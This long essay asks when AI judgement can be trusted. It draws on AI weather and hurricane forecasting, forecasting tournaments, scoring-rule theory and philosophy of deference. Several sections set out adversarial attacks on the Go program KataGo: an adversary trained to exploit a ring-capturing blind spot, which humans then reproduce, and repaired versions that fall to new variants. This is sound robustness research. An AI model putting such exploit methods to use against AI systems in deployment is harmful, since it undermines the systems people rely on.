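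They report other results only for records that occurred. Between 39 and 45 per cent of these exceeded every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. When London broke its July record in 2022, the temperature exceeded every member of the physics-based ensemble even 12 hours ahead, while the AI models still gave such heat a substantial probability. These figures matter to anyone who issues heat warnings, but a model that forecast temperatures too high every day would also score well on them.

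Here, too, the result depends on which dataset is used as the truth. ECMWF's analysis contains 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight Greenwich time, three days ahead. They also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, a more independent test because neither AI model had trained directly on the station data. WeatherNext 2 again did better than the physics-based ensemble on records, by 10 per cent three days ahead and 19 per cent three and a half days ahead.

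### Further beyond the record

A temperature just above the old record may not test extrapolation very hard, so Van Velthoven and colleagues moved the threshold further beyond the record, in steps scaled to how much each place's monthly extremes usually vary. They tested four AI ensembles' forecasts of heat, cold and wind in 2022, made two to ten days ahead, with ERA5 as the main reference. Their main score works like the continuous ranked probability score but counts only thresholds beyond the chosen one. A forecast scores worse if it gives too little probability to a record that happens or too much to one that doesn't.

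In forecasts of heat two days ahead, the four AI ensembles scored 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record, and 55 to 62 per cent better two standard deviations beyond it. If the AI models' forecasts were capped near the edge of their training data, this advantage should shrink with distance from the record. But the physics-based ensemble forecast such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so an AI model could gain a great deal by raising fewer false alarms.

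| WeatherNext 2 compared with the physics-based ensemble, heat, two days ahead | At the old record | Two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on all cases | 20.8% better | 60.9% better |
| Scored only where the record fell | 3.1% worse | 17.9% worse |

With the old record as the threshold, about 99 per cent of its improvement came from cases in which no record was broken. Avoiding false alarms is useful because they waste money and reduce trust, but it is different from predicting a heatwave. The bottom row doesn't prove the opposite either, because it includes only cases chosen by their outcome and scores the whole distribution. Only 28 combinations of place and time were that far beyond the heat record, and some of them were probably from the same heatwave.

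The results for cold are stronger. There were 203 cases two standard deviations beyond the record, and all four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based one on the records that fell. WeatherNext 2's average penalty on these was about half that of the physics-based ensemble. The results for wind were mixed. Two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles beat the physics-based one at the record by 16 to 19 per cent, while the fourth, a small version of an older model, was 29 per cent worse. Ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 forecast the most extreme winds about five times as often as they occurred.

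A forecaster would therefore gain little from a general rule that AI models predict extremes that are too mild, because the direction of the error varies with the variable, the distance beyond the record and the dataset. Van Velthoven and colleagues warn that part of the AI models' growing advantage on heat may come from training on ERA5, which also defined the records. Both papers also cover a single year, so neither can show that an error found in 2022 would have recurred in 2023, and an error has to recur before anyone can correct for it.

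### Hurricane forecasters who see the AI's answer

These tests all compare one machine with another, but hurricane forecasts also allow a comparison with human experts. Every six hours during a storm, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center study the output of many models and issue an official forecast of the storm's track and intensity. In 2025 they used AI models in real time for the first time. Comparing their official forecasts with those of Google DeepMind's cyclone model can help show whether they could foresee or correct the model's errors.

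The National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts did not improve on those of DeepMind's model. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the center's own review, found that the official Atlantic forecasts beat almost every model, with average errors rising from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at five days. But DeepMind's model was slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and in the eastern Pacific it excelled from two to five days ahead. The comparison used a version of each model's forecast that was ready before the official deadline. For Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October, slides from NOAA, the center's parent agency, describe DeepMind's track forecasts as comparable to the official ones or slightly better.

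The gap has since grown. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, covering the Atlantic and Pacific up to 6 September 2026. In those figures, DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were up to 30 per cent more accurate than the official ones.

Forecasters may still have had something to add. In 2025 they had no past seasons to help them judge how much weight to give the new model, and a forecaster who gives a good model too little weight can lose to it even if her own information is useful. A more direct test would be whether DeepMind's tracks encompass the official ones.

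The center also aims to keep its official forecasts consistent. Models can swing back and forth from one run to the next, and an evacuation is hard to organise around a forecast that keeps moving. The center therefore changes its forecasts gradually and, according to Local 10, knowingly gives up some accuracy. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had smaller track errors overall than the official ones, but they jumped about while the official track moved steadily east. Franklin thought that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

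Both habits can make errors predictable. Suppose a new model run moves a storm's expected position 100 miles east. If such shifts are correct on average, a forecaster who moves only 50 miles can expect her forecast to be 50 miles too far west. If half of each shift typically reverses in the next run, 50 miles is the right move and the model's new position is predictably too far east. When a forecast is the best possible estimate given what the forecaster knows, its next revision is zero on average, because she would already have made any change she could expect. An archive of past runs could show whether DeepMind's jumps tend to reverse, which a single storm cannot.

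The official forecasts also had a directional error in the 2025 Atlantic season. They tended to place storms too far northeast or east-northeast, and the error grew with lead time. The center measured this bias after the season, so it would be foreseeable only if it returned the next year.

### Hurricane intensity

Forecasters did better on intensity. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the official forecasts predicted rapid intensification, a sudden strengthening of the wind, better than the models did. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts caught more cases and also scored higher on an index that takes false alarms into account, so their advantage did not come merely from predicting it more often. In 2026, according to Local 10, DeepMind was about as accurate as the official forecasts on intensity overall. The most accurate intensity forecasts came from a program called HCCA,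 which combines the better models and corrects each for its recent biases. At least some of those models therefore had biases regular enough for a program to correct.

ECMWF's AI model is the clearest case of an AI with a foreseeable error. In 2025 its track forecasts were more accurate than the experts' official ones, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that it showed essentially no skill on intensity. The model was well known to make storms much too weak. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a simple correction that cut the intensity error to a third when its developers tried it on the 2025 storms. Whether the correction works as well on new storms is still uncertain, and it does not yet apply to the AI ensembles that forecasters use most. Local 10 therefore predicted the direction of the error in advance, advising readers to expect those ensembles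 to underestimate hurricanes for the rest of the 2026 season.

### Testing forecasts of world events

Elections, wars and interest rates provide fewer cases for testing forecasts than the weather does. Forecasting tournaments ask people and AI systems questions such as whether a government will fall by December, and typically rank the forecasters by a proper scoring rule. This ranking measures only accuracy, not whether human forecasts or a betting market's price would still improve the AI's probabilities.

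Whether a market price improves an AI's forecast depends on what the AI has read and when it answered. If the AI saw the price first, the price may add little simply because the AI copied it. If the AI answered a week before the price was recorded, the price may improve its forecast only because it reflects another week of news. A fair test takes both forecasts at the same moment and records whether the AI had access to the price.

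The AI's error may be correctable even where the AI and the market agree. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen half the time, and that the AI and the market each give one such event a 70 per cent chance, or odds of 7 to 3. If they relied on separate evidence, multiplying the odds gives 49 to 9, or about 84 per cent. If they relied on the same news reports, 70 per cent is right. Both forecasters can be perfectly calibrated in either case. Averaging their forecasts gives 70 per cent in both cases, so a study that tried only averages could wrongly conclude that the market's forecast added no information.

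A series of forecasts on one question allows another test, based on the same rule about revisions as the hurricane tracks. Let p₀ be the first probability and Y the outcome, 1 or 0. The difference Y − p₀ is the sum of all the later changes, including the final jump to 1 or 0. If nobody can predict the next change from what the forecaster knows, the cross terms average zero, and the expected sum of the squared changes is

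E(Y − p₀)² = p₀(1 − p₀).

For questions that start at 20 per cent, the squared changes in an AI's forecast should add up to 0.16 on average if it updates correctly, counting the final move to 0 or 100 per cent. An AI that moves from 20 to 40 per cent and back adds 0.08 each time, so two round trips bring the total to 0.16 before the question is settled. On one question that could be chance. If the average over many questions is well above 0.16, the AI is overreacting to news, and an observer can expect part of its latest move to reverse. An average well below 0.16 suggests that it moves too slowly, provided that its first forecasts were calibrated.

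Some forecasting errors can be detected before the outcome is known. Suppose an AI gives a 60 per cent chance that the government will fall by December and, when asked separately, a 50 per cent chance that it will not. The two should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 110. Lowering each by five points improves the sum of the two Brier scores from 0.41 to 0.405 if the government falls, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it survives. Someone who knows nothing about the country can therefore improve the forecasts.

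Detecting other biases requires many resolved questions, and related questions provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. If an AI answers forty questions about the same war and a ceasefire settles most of them, its forecasts may all be too high or all too low for a single reason, leaving the researcher with closer to one independent case than forty.

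## Go programs stronger than champions and beaten by amateurs

A program that plays the board game Go estimates its chance of winning, much as a weather model estimates the chance of a record, but it also has to choose a move. The accuracy standard carries over easily to Go, where a program meets it by winning more often than experts do against a stated set of opponents. Yudkowsky calls the counterpart of the unpredictability standard instrumental efficiency. By Arbital's definition, an agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always serves its goal at least as well as the best strategy you can think of.

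Let a be the program's move and b any other move that a given expert can name. Let U be 1 if the program goes on to win after a move and 0 if it loses. The condition is then

E[U(b) − U(a) | G] ≤ 0 for every such b,

where G is again what the expert knows. An estimate can fail by being too high or too low, but a move fails only if the expert can name a better one. A move that wins 60 per cent of the time therefore passes even if another would win 70 per cent, as long as she can't find it.

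Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* illustrates this with two chess engines. A spectator watching an engine from 1985 might notice that "It likes to move its queen", meaning more often than winning requires. An ordinary spectator can't detect such a habit in an engine from 2015. If one of its moves looks bad to her, she should conclude that the move is better than she thought or that the one she preferred is worse.

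Arbital adds, however, that even modern chess programs are not so strong that every apparent mistake must actually be clever. A commenter there claims that an AI that isn't efficient at chess can't play superhuman chess. The same claim about Go looks false, unless we stop calling the best Go programs superhuman, as some people have proposed.

### How strong KataGo is

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties.

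In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019, is now much stronger. According to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026), experts think the 2016 AlphaGo would need a three-stone head start to play KataGo evenly.

KataGo's neural network lists plausible moves in a position and estimates each player's chance of winning. The program then tries out the promising moves, applies the network to the positions that follow, and revises its choice. This search is measured in visits, and KataGo plays better with more of them. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and its network was trained to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game.

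In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. He had put his chance of beating it at about 10 per cent, but he won the series 2–1. He had said beforehand that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). Even after winning, he wasn't confident that he could beat it consistently with two stones.

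In The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin also says that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. A player who starts 18 points behind a human opponent might do better to set traps, so Shin may have found a predictable weakness. But three games are little evidence, and he could not have used it to win without the extra stones.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The adversary learned by playing against this copy instead of against itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

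Their first adversary got KataGo to pass its turn too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. This worked only when KataGo did little or no search. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained another adversary against the repaired program, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Even at ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on good home hardware, KataGo lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

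This adversary is bad at Go. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice player, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, according to the project's page *Human games*. The adversary was at some disadvantage because its search still modeled him as KataGo, but the researchers doubt it would have won with a better model of him.

The novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats champions, who would easily beat the novice. No rating system that gives each player a single number can represent this cycle. The adversary also won 3.5 per cent of its games against ELF OpenGo, which it had never trained against. One of the researchers calculated that a player who won that often against the human world number one would rank among the top 250 in the world.

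A person can use the same strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on a popular Go server. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a top professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Against Leela Zero, another program, he won six of nine games at 4,096 visits.

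### A ring of stones

To use the trick, a player makes a small group that can survive inside KataGo's area. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The player then loosely surrounds the ring and starts filling its liberties, while KataGo plays elsewhere instead of saving the ring. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post explaining the research, describes KataGo losing from positions that a weak human player could easily win.

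KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning is also wrong. Wang and colleagues found that the estimate typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. KataGo may have lost any chance of saving the stones many moves earlier.

A spectator who followed the advice about chess engines would take KataGo's neglect of the ring as a sign that the ring was safe. An amateur who knows the trick can name a better move and can tell that KataGo's estimate of its winning chances is too high. If that estimate is 99 per cent and KataGo wins about 3 per cent of such games, the expected residual is 0.03 − 0.99 = −0.96. Someone could pick out these games beforehand by who the opponent was, so the error isn't explained by hindsight, which makes any program look overconfident in the games it lost.

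Wu suggested why the error occurs in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo had a convolutional network, in which each point on the board exchanges information mainly with its neighbours at each layer. Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. That works for a chain with two ends, but in a ring the totals can go round and include the same liberties again. The network might then count twelve liberties for a ring that has six, and rate it as safe.

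As evidence, Wu reports that in many of these positions the error disappeared when he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded. He also estimates that such large rings arise in fewer than one ordinary game in a thousand, so KataGo had little chance to learn a better method. He was more than 70 per cent confident that the explanation was broadly right.

### Repairs that new opponents got past

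In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with rings. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a later network that used only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, it won 47 per cent of games against them at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences. The first was the developers' own method of training on ring positions. For the second, the researchers alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how often each program lost to a newly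 trained adversary. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary.

| Program | Visits per move | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each of these figures shows only that an adversary can win at least that often, and a better one might win more. They can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries differed and some had more training than others.

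The rounds of training helped. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, and a separately trained new adversary that won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. Defending against any one known attack also took fewer resources than finding a new one. But every round produced another variation on the ring. Humans see the variations as much alike and can handle them about equally easily, but the network seemed to need to learn each one separately.

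The transformer's losses count against the part of Wu's explanation that blames convolution. Tseng and colleagues suspect the self-play training instead, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. One adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits by setting up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason.

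In an interview adapted in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because ring sizes, liberty counts and neighbouring fights combine in too many ways for added examples to cover. He points out that people can often grasp the idea from a few examples.

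KataGo moved to transformer networks in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new networks misread complicated fights less often, but it gives no results against adversaries. Stronger ordinary play is little reason to think that the weakness has gone, given the earlier transformer's results.

### When the opponent chooses the positions

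Suppose a dangerous ring appears in one in a thousand of a program's games. The program always loses those games and loses 1 per cent of the rest, so it loses about 1.1 per cent overall. Removing the fault would lower its loss rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, and testers would need about 3,000 ordinary games for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one ring. But an opponent who can produce a ring every time would win every game.

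More generally, let P(s) be how often a kind of position s occurs in ordinary games, Q(s) how often it occurs against a particular opponent, and ℓ(s) the program's chance of losing from it. If no kind of position becomes more than r times as common, then

Σ Q(s)ℓ(s) ≤ r · Σ P(s)ℓ(s).

If r is 5, the program that loses 1.1 per cent of ordinary games can lose at most 5.5 per cent of the new ones. If the opponent makes rings a thousand times as common, the limit is above 100 per cent and therefore useless. An average record therefore limits the losses only if there is a limit to how much the cases can change. A Go opponent tries to steer the game towards positions the program handles badly, whereas nothing steers the weather towards situations a forecasting model handles badly.

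Self-play did not remove KataGo's weakness, although idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that nobody can exploit. The same network played both sides in training, so if it evaluated a threatened ring as safe, neither side had much reason to attack one.

Human players did not find the weakness either. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw. A good player shown one of the ring positions could have seen that KataGo's estimate was wrong and corrected it, but such positions were so rare that players had almost no chance to notice the error.

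### Whether to call it superhuman

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that people win games by knowing things their opponents don't, and that the score doesn't depend on where the knowledge came from. If a friend, a book or a computer shows you a winning line against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and you play it, you have beaten him.

One critic replied that the title was misleading because people were using a strategy that a computer had found through a great deal of computation. The critic argued that someone who could query a simulation of Carlsen millions of times might also find a way to beat him, and doubted that this person would deserve the credit. Wang and colleagues also still call KataGo "superhuman", even while showing how to beat it.

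The critic is right that the comparison with humans is uneven, since nobody has searched a champion for weaknesses in this way. But the trick is simple enough for a person to carry out unaided, and it also works against programs that the adversary never trained on. A champion who fell for it once would probably avoid it in the next game, whereas a program with a fixed network can keep losing to it.

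Both sides accept the results of the games but disagree about what "superhuman" means. KataGo is stronger than any human against opponents who play ordinary Go, and Shin's remark about even games is true in that sense. If "superhuman" means that no human can beat it without a head start, Pelrine's games show that it was not superhuman in 2023. A human expert could still reproduce attacks on the May 2024 network.

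Tseng and colleagues call a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not. They report that none of the defences they tested achieved this.

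## Which standard justifies trusting an AI's judgement

A Go player choosing between her own move and KataGo's will usually do better with KataGo's. If she knows about the rings, she will do better still by checking for one before she plays the move. So she can have good reason to prefer the program's judgement and still be able to improve on it.

Whether an AI is better than an expert can also depend on the scoring rule, since it may beat her on one rule and lose on another. Even an AI that beats her on every proper scoring rule may give answers that she could improve.

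### When the ranking depends on the measure

Suppose an AI and a physician each estimate the chance that a patient will return to hospital within a month. Of 100 patients, 50 return. The AI gives 50 patients a 70 per cent chance, and 35 of them return. It gives the other 50 a 30 per cent chance, and 15 return. The physician recognises seven patients who are certain to return and seven who are certain not to. She cannot tell the other 86 apart, so she gives each a 50 per cent chance, and 43 return. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated.

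The hospital can also send a nurse to visit a patient at home. If a visit gains four units if the patient would otherwise have returned to hospital, and loses six if not, it is worth making when the chance of return is above 60 per cent. If it instead gains one and loses nine, the chance has to be above 90 per cent.

| Measure | AI | Physician | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.215 | AI |
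| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 0.611 | 0.596 | Physician |
| Total gain from visits, gain 4 or lose 6 | 50 | 28 | AI |
| Total gain from visits, gain 1 or lose 9 | 0 | 7 | Physician |

With the same forecasts and the same patients, the AI outperforms the physician under the Brier score but not under the logarithmic score. Both scoring rules are proper, but the logarithmic score gives more credit for justified certainty, which only the physician has. Which forecaster is more useful also depends on the hospital's costs. When a needless visit is very expensive, the AI identifies no patients worth visiting, while the physician identifies seven.

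### When the ranking cannot reverse

Krüger and Ziegel (2019), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, studied when a ranking holds without such reversals. They define one forecast as dominating another if it does at least as well on every scoring rule suited to forecasts of the mean. For a yes-or-no event, the mean is the event's probability, so these are the proper scoring rules.

There are infinitely many such rules, but it is enough to check one simple score for each threshold t. If a forecaster is calibrated, that score depends on how much she would gain by taking a bet whenever her forecast X is above t, where the bet wins 1 − t if the event happens and loses t if it does not. Her average gain is

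E[max(X − t, 0)].

One calibrated forecaster dominates another if this gain is at least as large at every threshold. In the hospital example, the AI gains more at 60 per cent and the physician gains more at 90 per cent, so neither dominates.

Krüger and Ziegel prove that one calibrated forecast dominates another exactly when you can reproduce its distribution by starting with the other forecast and adding changes that average zero at each of that forecast's values. The dominant forecast is therefore more spread out, and a calibrated forecaster can move further from the average only by having more information about the outcome. A larger variance does not guarantee dominance. In the example, the AI's forecasts have a variance of 0.040 and the physician's 0.035, yet the AI does not dominate. If both forecasts are calibrated and normally distributed, however, the one with the larger variance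 dominates.

A forecaster can add useful information even when another dominates it. In one of Krüger and Ziegel's examples, the outcome is the sum of four independent quantities, each equally likely to add a day to a patient's stay or subtract one. The AI's forecast uses the first two quantities, the physician's uses only the third, and nobody knows the fourth. The AI's mean squared error is 2 and the physician's is 3, and the AI also does better on every other suitable score. But adding the physician's forecast to the AI's cuts the error from 2 to 1. In the same way, the physician who knows about the patient's home can add information to the forecast of the formula that uses the medical file.

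A forecast can even dominate while making errors that anyone with its record could correct. Krüger and Ziegel compared a survey of professional forecasters of American inflation with two simple methods, repeating the latest figure and averaging the latest four. From 1984 to 2018, the survey had the lowest mean squared error at every horizon. If the figures follow a normal distribution, which their tests did not contradict, the estimates imply that the survey dominated in six of the ten comparisons, including the one with repeating the latest figure to forecast four quarters ahead. Yet at that horizon, when the survey forecast inflation one point above its average, actual inflation averaged only two thirds of a point above it.

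Dominance also covers only scores suited to the mean, so it guarantees nothing if the hospital switches to absolute error or needs a percentile to decide how many beds to prepare.

### Letting Alice decide

Philosophers have studied a similar question about individuals, which is what it takes to defer to someone else's probabilities. The simplest answer is Reflection, the rule that once you learn an expert's probability, you adopt it as your own. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why this rule is too strong. Suppose an expert is only 70 per cent sure that her own opinions are the ones to follow. On the assumption that they are, you must be certain that they are, but Reflection requires you to adopt all her opinions, including her 70 per cent. So you cannot apply Reflection to every opinion of an expert who doubts herself, even if she is excellent.

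An earlier fix was to adopt the opinions an expert would have if someone told her that she was the expert. This is too weak, because you could count as deferring to someone who always gives an 80 per cent chance to the wrong one of two possibilities. Her mistake disappears once she learns which possibility is true.

Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to an expert when you would rather base every decision on her probabilities than on your own, while keeping your own goals. If this holds for every decision on a particular question, you have total trust in her on that question. They show that you can have this kind of trust without satisfying Reflection, even when the expert has no doubts about herself, provided that you defer to her on only some questions.

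Suppose Alice forecasts the chance of rain, always as 100, 75, 25 or 0 per cent. You know her record over 120 days and expect it to continue, but you know nothing else about tomorrow's weather.

| Alice's forecast | Days | Rainy days | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 75% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 25% | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 0% |

It rained on half of the days, so your unaided forecast is 50 per cent. When Alice says 75 per cent, you should move to 70, because she is slightly overconfident. You therefore violate Reflection. But suppose someone offers you a bet that wins £28 if it rains and loses £72 if it does not, which is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72 per cent. Over the 120 days there are three ways to decide:

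- On your own, you never take the bet, so you gain nothing.
- If Alice decides for you, she takes it on the sixty days when she says 75 or 100 per cent. She loses £100 on the first fifty and wins £280 on the other ten, for a total gain of £180.
- If you hear her forecast and then decide, you take the bet only when she says 100 per cent, and gain £280.

For this decision, Alice's forecasts (Brier score 0.177) are better than your unaided forecast (0.250), and your corrected version of her forecasts is better still (0.175).

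Would you let her take every such bet for you? Let t be the chance of rain above which a bet is worth taking. Total trust requires two things for every t:

E[Y | f ≥ t] ≥ t and E[Y | f ≤ t] ≤ t,

where f is Alice's forecast and Y is 1 if it rains. When she says at least 75 per cent, it rains on 45 days out of 60, which is exactly 75 per cent. Her certain days make up for her overconfidence on the others. When she says at most 25 per cent, it rains on 15 days out of 60. The conditions hold at the other thresholds too.

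If t is above 50 per cent, you would never bet if you decided for yourself. The days Alice bets on have, on average, at least a t chance of rain, so she does not lose on average. If t is below 50 per cent, you would always bet. The days Alice skips have, on average, at most a t chance of rain, so you do not lose on average by skipping them. Whatever the stakes, you can expect to do at least as well by letting her decide. Dorst and colleagues had conjectured, but not proved, that total trust in an expert's estimates was also enough for decisions that depend on more complicated questions.

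Total trust has a close, proven connection with accuracy. You totally trust an expert's estimate of a quantity if and only if you expect it to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable, roughly, if you always expect your own best estimate to score better than any other fixed number. This is the personal counterpart of forecast dominance. It depends on what you expect, so someone with false beliefs about Alice's record could trust her totally and be wrong to do so.

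Expecting Alice to do better on one measure is not enough to justify trusting her judgement. Suppose it rained on only 60 per cent of the days when she said 75, and on 40 per cent of the days when she said 25. Her Brier score would be 0.219, still better than your 0.250. But if she took the £28 bet on your behalf, she would lose £320 over the 120 days, while you would have kept your money by staying at 50 per cent. Dorst and colleagues give a case that does not satisfy total trust, in which you expect an expert to have the better Brier score on every question, yet when she says 90 per cent, you move your own estimate only to 80.

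### Choosing the AI and ignoring yourself

Total trust justifies using an AI's answer instead of your unaided judgement. If you can see the answer before you decide, you have a third option, which is to use both. Ignoring your own judgement at that point is justified only if

E[Y | G, f] = f,

where G is everything else you know. This is Reflection applied with all your information taken into account, and it is also the stricter form of the unpredictability standard. As the earlier proof showed, an AI can be more accurate than you without meeting it.

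Even the choice between the AI and your unaided judgement depends on G. In the earlier example, the calibrated formula reads only the medical file and the physician knows only about the patient's home. Their mean squared errors over all patients are 2 and 5. If she has learned that this patient's home will add b days, her expected squared error for this patient is still 5, but the formula's is b² + 1 because it misses the whole effect of the home.

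| Days added by the home | Formula | Physician alone | Formula's estimate plus b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

She should prefer her own rough estimate to the formula's, even if she can use only one, when the home changes the stay by more than two days in either direction. This happens for about one patient in twenty-two. By some measures other than squared error, she should also prefer her own estimate at smaller values of b.

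So if a hospital must use either the formula for everyone or the physician's estimate for everyone, the accuracy standard can justify using the formula. It justifies the physician in choosing the formula for this patient only if she knows of no relevant difference between him and the patients in the record. In every row of the table where b is not zero, she would do better to use both the formula and her own estimate.

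### The track-record argument

Some philosophers have nevertheless argued that a superior track record is reason enough to set your own judgement aside. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, made the argument about authorities in general, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers what follows if AI systems can be authorities too. The resulting view, which he calls AI preemptionism, is that a reliable AI's output should replace your own reasons for or against a claim instead of being added to them.

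For a yes-or-no question, the argument goes like this:

1. The AI is right more often than you on questions of this kind.
2. If you always adopt its answer, you will be right as often as it is.
3. If you give its answer extra weight but keep your own opinion in play, you will still disagree with it sometimes, and in those cases you will be wrong more often than the AI.
4. So you will be right most often if you always adopt its answer.

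The first premise is the accuracy standard, and the second is obviously true, but the third does not follow from them. Suppose that in 100 cases the AI is right in 90 and you are right in 70. You disagree in 30, and the AI is right in 25 of those. After giving the AI's answer extra weight, you still disagree with it in six. These are the cases in which you were most confident, so they are not a random sample of the 30. The track records are compatible with your being right in either one or four of the six. If you are right in one, your final answers are correct in 86 cases, and you should have followed the AI. If you are right in four, they are correct in 92, and you do better than the AI.

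The third premise therefore assumes that you cannot tell when the AI is likely to be wrong. This assumption is the unpredictability standard, or at least the part of it that applies to yes-or-no answers.

Lange mentions a model by the philosopher Bokros that examines the dispute purely in terms of expected accuracy. Bokros defends the third premise against critics such as Jennifer Lackey, who suggest that you could defer except when you are sure the authority is wrong. According to Bokros, if you could reliably pick out the authority's mistakes, you would be better placed than the authority to judge those claims. It would then not be your authority on them, and the argument for deferring would never have applied to them.

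This reply works for yes-or-no answers. If you know the AI is more likely wrong than right about a claim, your opposite answer is more likely to be right. But the reply makes the first premise much harder to establish. You now have to know that the AI is better than you on this claim, given everything you know, and you can't learn that from its average record.

The reply fails for numerical estimates. When the physician knows that the home will add one day, the formula's expected squared error is 2 and hers is 5. The formula is the authority by Bokros's definition, even for this patient, but she can reduce its expected squared error to 1 by adding a day to its estimate. She can know something about the formula's error even though her own estimate of the stay is less accurate.

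Bokros accepts that extra evidence creates exceptions. In one example, an amateur detective finds a clue that the police do not have. The chief inspector probably still has the better overall view of the case, but the detective should try to believe what she would believe if she had the clue, rather than simply adopt her opinion. Bokros thinks such exceptions are rare, because an outsider seldom has both relevant evidence that an authority lacks and the skill to interpret it.

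The poor results of staff who overrode a checklist's risk levels suggest that the second doubt is serious. But the claim that such cases are rare is less convincing for an algorithm with fixed inputs than for a chief inspector, whom the detective can telephone with new information. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, for example, has no input for a patient's use of blood thinners.

The Alice example shows that the third premise can fail even without extra evidence about the case. You knew nothing about the weather, but you could tell from her record that 75 per cent should be 70. A defender of replacement could say that you have still put aside your own reasons about rain and are just reading her forecast correctly. That seems fair, but it changes the conclusion, because you are no longer adopting the authority's answer and you need evidence about her calibration to know what to adopt instead.

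### Doubts about the authority

Bokros's own conclusion is closer to the critics' position than the defence of the third premise suggests. People are rarely certain that someone else is in a better position than they are. Bokros therefore recommends a weighted average:

new probability = w × the AI's probability + (1 − w) × your own,

where w is your probability that the AI is superior to you on this claim. If you are 90 per cent sure that it is, the AI says 80 per cent and you would have said 40, you should move to 76. Your own opinion plays some part unless w is exactly 1.

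This is a reasonable way to express doubt about whether the AI is better than you, but being better is not the condition that matters. If you are certain that Alice is a better forecaster than you, then w = 1 and your answer would be 75 per cent, when the right answer is 70. Bokros also notes that the average is unsuitable if you have evidence the other party doesn't have. The physician who knows that the home will add a day should add a day to the formula's estimate instead of averaging it with her own.

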